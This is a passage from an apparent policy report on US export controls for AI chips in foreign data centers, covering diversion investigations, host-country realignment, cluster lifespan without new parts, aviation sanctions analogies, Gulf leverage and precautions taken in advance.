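| Listed by mistake, never shipped | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sold and still missing | – | – | 400 | 280 |
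| Sold and recovered | – | – | – | 120 |
| Unexplained | 800 | 400 | – | – |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

**Day 30.** The server builder confirms that 300 chips are at its repair center, and Nvidia finds that 100 serial numbers belong to chips that never left its warehouse. That explains half of the gap, so BIS would have been wrong to accuse the operator of diverting all 800 chips. The other 400 were in 50 complete servers, which looks more like a sale than a series of breakdowns. BIS keeps the license suspended, which it can enforce itself, and asks Malaysia to help trace the servers because it can't search the operator's offices.

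**Day 90.** The repaired chips are back. Malaysian officials have obtained invoices showing that the operator sold the 50 servers to a local reseller. The sale needed a US license because it was an in-country transfer, so the operator violated US export rules wherever the servers are now. BIS issues a temporary denial order against the reseller, which hid the purchase and may do the same again. The order lasts until day 270, and BIS must request any renewal by day 250.

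The operator says a manager made the sale without permission. BIS tells it to send a full inventory every month and prepares a civil case. The 400 chips were worth $16 million, so if BIS treats the sale as one transaction, the penalty could reach $32 million. BIS can make new licenses depend on payment, but it can't force the operator to shut down the chips it still has.

**Day 180.** Malaysian police have searched the reseller's warehouse and found 15 of the servers, with 120 chips. Shipping records suggest that the other 35 went to Hong Kong without the permit that Malaysian law requires. BIS puts the reseller on the Entity List. The Justice Department considers charging its director, who has left for China and is unlikely to be extradited. The 280 missing chips probably cannot be recovered.

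BIS must also decide what to do with the suspended order. If the operator has explained the sale, paid the penalty and passed a second count, BIS could release 1,000 of the 5,000 chips and check them before releasing more. Refusing the order permanently would give the operator little reason to keep cooperating.

The outcome would be much worse if Malaysia blocked every inquiry after the first visit. If BIS asked for a second visit on day 10, it could start the Unverified List process on day 70. If that listing took two weeks, the second deadline would pass on day 144. By day 180, the operator might be on the Entity List, but BIS would still not know how many of the 800 chips were diverted, and the operator would still be running the other 9,200.

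## When a host government or operator changes allegiance

US controls on installed chips work best while the operator wants more American hardware and the host government is willing to help. Either condition can change during the years a chip stays in service. A data center can get a new owner, and a government that once welcomed inspectors can decide it has more to gain from China.

### Four cases

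Suppose a Malaysian company with 10,000 chips sells most of its shares to a fund whose main investor is a Chinese cloud provider. Company filings, new directors and new system administrators would give some warning. Influence gained through a large loan would be easier to miss, because a lender doesn't have to appear in the share register. Nearly all the usual controls would still work, since Malaysian police could enter the building and BIS could refuse the next license. The main danger is that they would work too slowly, because the new owner could change customers the day after the sale.

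A host government that quietly stops helping is harder to recognize. An inspection might slip from March to May, customs records might arrive without serial numbers, and a prosecution might stall. Each of these could have an innocent cause, so BIS would learn more from the trend than from any single incident. If a government took 10 days to approve visits one year and 45 the next, something has probably changed. If the operator still wants American chips, location checks and the threat of refusing new shipments keep working.

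A government that realigns openly gives more public signs, such as buying arms from a US rival or expelling American officials. Operators might also order several years' worth of spare parts. After the realignment, China could use the chips remotely without any of them leaving the country.

A seizure may come with only days of warning. Signs include police at the site, an order to keep equipment in the country, and an emergency law on foreign property. If an American company runs the site, it can lock accounts and delete the keys that decrypt stored data before it loses the building. That protects the data and any AI models, but whoever takes over can still erase the machines and install new software.

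| Control | Operator changes hands | Host quietly obstructs | Host openly realigns | Host seizes the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Works | Slow or incomplete | Unlikely | Stops |
| Local police and courts | Work | Slow or inactive | Stop | Work against the United States |
| Remote location checks | Work if the operator keeps chips connected | Same | Probably stop soon | Stop |
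| Refusing new chips and parts | Works | Works | Hurts, but a rival may replace some | Same |
| American operator's control of accounts | Works, if there is one | Works | Works while the company stays | Useful for hours or days |

Avellar and Grunewald class five of their ten verification methods as not invasive, but these may not keep working after a break with the host. Four of them rely on documents or on checks of customers and declared uses. Only the fifth, location checks, measures the chips themselves, and an operator can stop those checks by disconnecting the chips.

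### What a cluster needs from outside

Installed chips would not switch off after a cutoff, but the cluster would wear down gradually.

| Need | Effect of losing the usual supplier | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare chips and server parts | Broken servers stay off, or staff strip them to repair others | Gray-market parts, Chinese repair shops |
| Firmware and drivers | Installed versions keep working but get no fixes | Copies obtained through other companies |
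| Networking gear | Working chips lose contact with one another | Chinese equipment for ordinary links, but not for Nvidia's links inside a rack |
| Vendor engineers | Difficult faults take longer to fix | Former employees, engineers from a rival country |
| Power and cooling | Servers stop at once | The host's own grid; cooling parts from many countries |
| Skilled staff | Small faults last longer and stop more work | Local or foreign recruits |

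Losing software support would hurt an operator more over time. According to Fortune (2025), analysts at Alpine Macro estimate that software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as its initial version. An operator cut off soon after buying new chips might miss much of that improvement.

Individual network links and switches rarely fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. If each of 10,000 chips had its own link, about six links would fail a month. Alibaba also reported critical errors or crashes in 0.051% of those switches each month. In a cluster with 300 of them, one would fail about every six or seven months, though a single switch failure can disconnect many chips.

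Staff matter because even healthy clusters need constant attention. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model on 992 A100s, it had to restart the run more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. A fault in a helper processor on one GPU kept a machine out of service for 23 hours, and a memory error lasted 17 days because monitoring was too poor to trigger a reset.

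The UAE may be vulnerable to losing foreign AI staff during a crisis. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that about 15% of the country's AI workers were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and Singapore. But running servers takes different skills from developing AI models, and a country that had sided with China could probably recruit Chinese technicians.

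About a dozen companies in China already repair advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls bar from the country, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* describes one that handles up to 500 chips a month and tests them in a room with 256 servers. One company charges $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, according to Profit's *China’s underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans*. Even if 9% of the chips in a 10,000-chip cluster failed each year, only 75 a month would need repair. A willing Chinese workshop could handle them, provided the damage was repairable.

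### How long installed chips would remain useful

Published failure rates differ widely. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 148 interruptions from GPU failures and 72 from GPU memory failures. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, scales this up to about 9% of chips a year. The supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced only 0.45% a year. The 9% figure is based on interruptions, which a restart can sometimes fix, while the 0.45% figure covers only chips that staff replaced. Meta's chips were probably also working harder.

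IBM has reported a much higher failure rate, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures. Each month 2–5% of hardware fails, and many failures need repair by the vendor. The figure appears to cover more than the GPUs.

These rates allow a rough estimate for a cluster of 10,000 chips that gets no new parts. Each row assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that every failure is permanent unless staff repair it. Estimates based on IBM's figures also assume that a failed server takes all its chips out of use.

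| Assumption | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45% of chips fail a year | 9,960 | 9,870 | 9,780 |
| 9% of chips fail a year | 9,100 | 7,540 | 6,240 |
| 2% of servers fail a month, and staff strip one to repair every four others | 9,530 | 8,660 | 7,860 |
| 2% of servers fail a month, with no repairs | 7,850 | 4,830 | 2,980 |
| 5% of servers fail a month, with no repairs | 5,400 | 1,580 | 460 |

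In the worst row, half the chips are out of service after about 13 months. In the top three rows, more than half still work after five years. The bottom two rows are probably too pessimistic, because a server with a failed power supply still contains eight working chips.

Estimates of service life also vary widely. Shilov reports an unnamed Google architect's view that data center GPUs last only one to three years. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, gives examples of much longer use. The Summit supercomputer ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. These examples are better evidence than an anonymous remark, but both owners could get parts and help from their suppliers.

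A well-staffed operator with some spare parts could therefore plausibly keep most of its chips working for three to five years after a cutoff, while a poorly staffed one might manage only one or two. These estimates are least certain for Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell racks, because nobody has run them for five years even with full support.

Large training runs would be disrupted first because they need thousands of chips to work together. Cui and colleagues estimate that such systems need 5–20% more capacity than the job uses, to cover failures. At that rate, a cluster with 10,000 working chips could support a job that uses about 8,300 to 9,500 of them. Answering users' questions would be disrupted less, because a service can spread requests over whichever servers are working.

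Old chips also fall behind new ones. Epoch AI measures this with a chip's "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the last known model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. Suppose new chips get 40% faster each year and an isolated cluster loses 9% of its chips annually. After three years, it would have 75% of its chips but only about 27% of the computing power of a new cluster of the original size. Refusing to sell new chips would then hurt the operator more than refusing to sell parts. The old cluster would still be useful for running finished models, and a government could use it for surveillance or military work that doesn't require the newest hardware.

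### Aircraft after a break with the supplier

Aircraft provide better evidence than computers of what happens when a country keeps advanced equipment but loses its supplier. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western companies stopped supplying its airlines with parts and technical support (Michigan Public, 2022). Foreign leasing companies owned more than two-fifths of the airlines' Airbus and Boeing jets and demanded them back. DW's *Sanctions* reports that the demand covered more than 500 aircraft worth well over $10 billion. In March, Russia let its airlines register the aircraft in Russia. Vadim Lukashevich, a Russian aviation expert, told DW that this "effectively meant we have stolen the planes".

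Some experts had expected Russian commercial aviation to collapse within two weeks, according to DW. Philip (2023) reports in *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* that a year later the airlines were still flying 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, down from 544. After four years, many airlines were carrying nearly as many passengers as before the war, using parts bought through China, India, Turkey, the UAE and Central Asia, according to JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*.

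The cutoff still did damage. Russian airlines withdrew 58 aircraft in 2024, leaving 1,138, according to Russian figures in Odessa Journal. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia's aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft* quotes the head of Russia's aviation regulator as predicting that 339 aircraft will be retired by 2030, about 109 of them foreign. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia is dismantling brand-new aircraft for parts, Euromaidan Press reports. Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions work, but its claim is consistent with Russian airlines continuing to fly, since they could strip some aircraft to keep others in service.

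Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s, along with pilot training and ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the 1979 revolution, the new government considered selling the jets back, but it needed them when Iraq invaded in 1980. It kept 20 to 30 flying during the eight-year war by taking parts from the others. It quickly used up its stockpile of spare parts and used smugglers and front companies to get more.

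Some of the help came from the United States, which sold Iran F-14 parts during the Iran-Contra affair and sold surplus parts to dealers who resold them to Iran, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. Departing American technicians had sabotaged 16 of the fighters' long-range missiles, but Iran later repaired all of them with parts stolen from the US Navy, an Iranian captain says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Persian Cats*. When the Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them shredded to keep the parts from Iran.

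Iran had about 30 F-14s in 2015, at least 12 of them flyable, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015). The aviation analyst Tom Cooper told Michigan Public that about 10 were operational when the 2026 war began.

| Equipment | Time after the cutoff | Reported in working order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus and Boeing jets in Russia | 1 year | 467 of 544, or 86% |
| Iran's F-14s | About 6 years | At least 25 of 79, or 32%, in a flyover of Tehran |
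| Iran's F-14s | About 36 years | At least 12 of 79, or 15% |
| Iran's F-14s | About 46 years | About 10 of 79, or 13% |

Turkey's removal from the F-35 program ended differently because the aircraft had not reached Turkey. Turkey signed a contract for Russia's S-400 air defense system in 2017, and the United States expelled it from the program when the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 F-35s, but its first few were still in Arizona for pilot training, so it had none at home to keep flying. The expulsion also forced the Pentagon to find other suppliers for the more than 900 F-35 parts that Turkish companies made.

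None of these cases matches chips closely. A faulty aircraft puts hundreds of lives at risk, while a faulty chip usually risks only a failed job, so data center operators can tolerate far worse maintenance. But an aircraft remains useful for decades, whereas an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years. In this respect, Iran's long record exaggerates what an isolated cluster could achieve.

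Parts are easier to find for Russia's airliners than for Iran's F-14s, because thousands of similar airliners are in service worldwide, while only the US Navy also flew the F-14. Chips are more like the airliners, since millions are in use and China has an industry that repairs them. The F-35 is a good comparison for chips awaiting shipment but almost no use for understanding those already installed. It does show that a supplier can have two years' warning, as the United States did after Turkey's S-400 contract, and still have time to act if deliveries have barely begun.

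### Who gains leverage in the Gulf

One view is that American chips tie Gulf governments to Washington. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply high-end chips at the scale Saudi Arabia and the UAE want, so it can demand that they cut back on Chinese investments and suppliers. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) goes further, saying that dependence on American cloud services can give Washington "real veto power". It also warns that Washington could easily lose this leverage if operators don't follow the rules or an attack takes the data centers offline.

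G42's break with Huawei and Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei support this view. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026) credits chip approvals with helping to bring about both but calls the result only a partial success. Lawfare reports that control of the Chinese investments G42 gave up passed to another investment vehicle, which the UAE's national security adviser also controls. American pressure therefore changed the company's holdings but may not have ended the Emirati state's financial interest in China's AI industry.

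The opposing view is that large clusters give their hosts leverage over the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host could use American dependence on its data centers during a diplomatic dispute. Moving the work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the 2026 war, describes the Gulf as dependent on American technology and the United States as dependent on Gulf energy and money to expand AI quickly. It predicts that this mutual dependence will tie Washington more closely to a region that official US strategy treats as less important than before.

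The balance may depend on how much the next shipment adds. Suppose the UAE receives the same number of chips every year for four years. The fifth shipment would add 25% to its installed computing power if chips never improved, but about 54% if each year's chips were 40% faster than the last. American leverage therefore lasts longer when chips improve quickly and the host wants to stay near the frontier, because a government content with older chips has much less to lose from being cut off.

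The United States also has less leverage over a host country when it wants something else from that country. After the war with Iran began, Emirati officials approached the White House about chip access and pointed to the trade benefits India had received as a defense partner, according to The Jerusalem Post. They got most of what they wanted in July. Just Security argues that the United States gave up valuable control over computing power and received no visible new security commitments or concessions on China in return. The Emiratis may have made private promises, but the public record is consistent with the view that a useful military ally can negotiate better chip access than a country that is only a customer.

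### The war with Iran

The UAE sided with the United States in the 2026 war with Iran. The war may have made the UAE less likely to change allegiance, since Iran attacked it and the United States rewarded it. But the two countries had a common enemy in that war, so the UAE's choice is much weaker evidence of what it would do in a crisis between the United States and China.

The war also showed that friendly data centers can be vulnerable. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. Two in the UAE were hit directly, and a drone landed near the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of Iran's attempt to respond to military force by inflicting economic pain.

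Amazon divides its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but in Bahrain the damage from Iranian strikes spread to several zones. In September, the company said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers in both countries had already moved.

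American ownership did not protect these sites and may have made them more attractive targets. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

The danger has affected investment too. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a planned campus in Abu Dhabi by mid-September, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Just Security estimates that a six-month construction delay, slightly higher building costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of investment would make a UAE data center less profitable than an American one. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's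 *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These might withstand drones better, but an attacker could still reach their power lines and cooling equipment.

A destroyed chip is a smaller problem for export controls than a captured one because nobody can use it. But a strike also makes the chip inventory unreliable. If a building holding 2,000 chips burned, the operator could claim that all of them were lost and sell any that survived. To check, BIS would need to match serial numbers in the wreckage to the original list, possibly while the area was still under attack.

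### Precautions before the break

The United States has to take most precautions while relations with the host are still good. If the host later changes allegiance, some of these precautions work without its help, but others depend on a promise that it may no longer keep.

| Precaution | Main benefit | Does it depend on the host's goodwill? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American ownership of the chips | A legal claim if the operator misbehaves | Yes, to recover the chips |
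| American operation of the site | Control over accounts, customers and staff | Partly, because the host controls access and power |
| A limit on computing power in one country | A smaller loss in all four cases | No |
| Staged delivery | Chips not yet shipped stay out of reach | No |
| A contract right to remove hardware | Recovery of installed chips | Yes, almost entirely |
| Replacement parts only in exchange for broken ones | A smaller stockpile after a cutoff | No, for parts not yet shipped |

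Operating a data center gives a company more control over the chips inside than owning them does. Foreign companies owned many of Russia's airliners, but Russian airlines had the aircraft and the state protected them. An American company that owned chips in a data center run by someone else could end up in the same position as those foreign owners. An American operator decides who gets an account and can shut customers out. If the host openly realigns, the operator can also withdraw its software and staff, although the chips would remain in the country.

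Having American companies operate data centers abroad protects the chips well if a local company changes sides, but poorly if the host government does. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 20% going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. If G42 alone changed sides after one full year of imports, American companies would still control 400,000 chips, but all 500,000 would be at risk if the Emirati government seized every data center.

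Some proposals would extend American law to foreign data centers. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions "data embassies", where data would be subject to US jurisdiction. It was unclear whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it. This legal status could help an American company resist a request for its customers' files, but it would not stop soldiers from removing the servers, and the host could stop recognizing it.

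War on the Rocks proposes contracts that automatically reduce a customer's computing power if barred companies or personnel become involved. This could work well where an American cloud company controls the service. Where a local operator runs the chips, the company would need that operator to carry out the reduction, unless the chips had the renewable digital license discussed earlier.

Limiting the share of computing power in any one country is more dependable because it works before shipment. The repealed Diffusion Rule would have capped that share at 7% for some companies. But such a limit can keep companies from building where power is cheapest, and a host with fewer chips may feel less tied to Washington. A national limit gives little protection against a regional war, as the attacks on both Bahrain and the UAE showed. The United States would also need a limit for the Gulf as a whole.

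Staged delivery works in the same way, and the F-35s that Turkey never received show its value. But it gives the supplier no leverage after the last delivery. Spare parts should also be supplied gradually. Iran received ten years' worth with its F-14s, which helped it fight a long war after its break with the United States. A supplier could keep most spares for a Gulf cluster outside the region and send a replacement chip only after receiving the broken one. This would slow repairs for honest operators, so the supplier might allow a local stock large enough for one or two months. The exchanges would also give BIS a running record of which chips had failed.

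A contract right to remove hardware has limited power because its holder would still need permission to take the hardware to the airport. Transport itself is feasible, since the 1,250 eight-chip servers in a 10,000-chip cluster would weigh about 160 tonnes, which two large cargo aircraft could carry. Malaysia's rule requiring 30 days' notice for chip exports is meant to stop smuggling, but it would also give an unfriendly government time to block a removal.

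Such a right is still worth having when an operator changes hands and the host government remains cooperative. The contract should let the American owner act as soon as a sale is announced or an inspection is refused, without waiting for proof of diversion. The foreign companies that leased aircraft to Russian airlines had a strong legal claim to their planes, but by the time they demanded them back, the Russian government no longer cared about honoring such claims.
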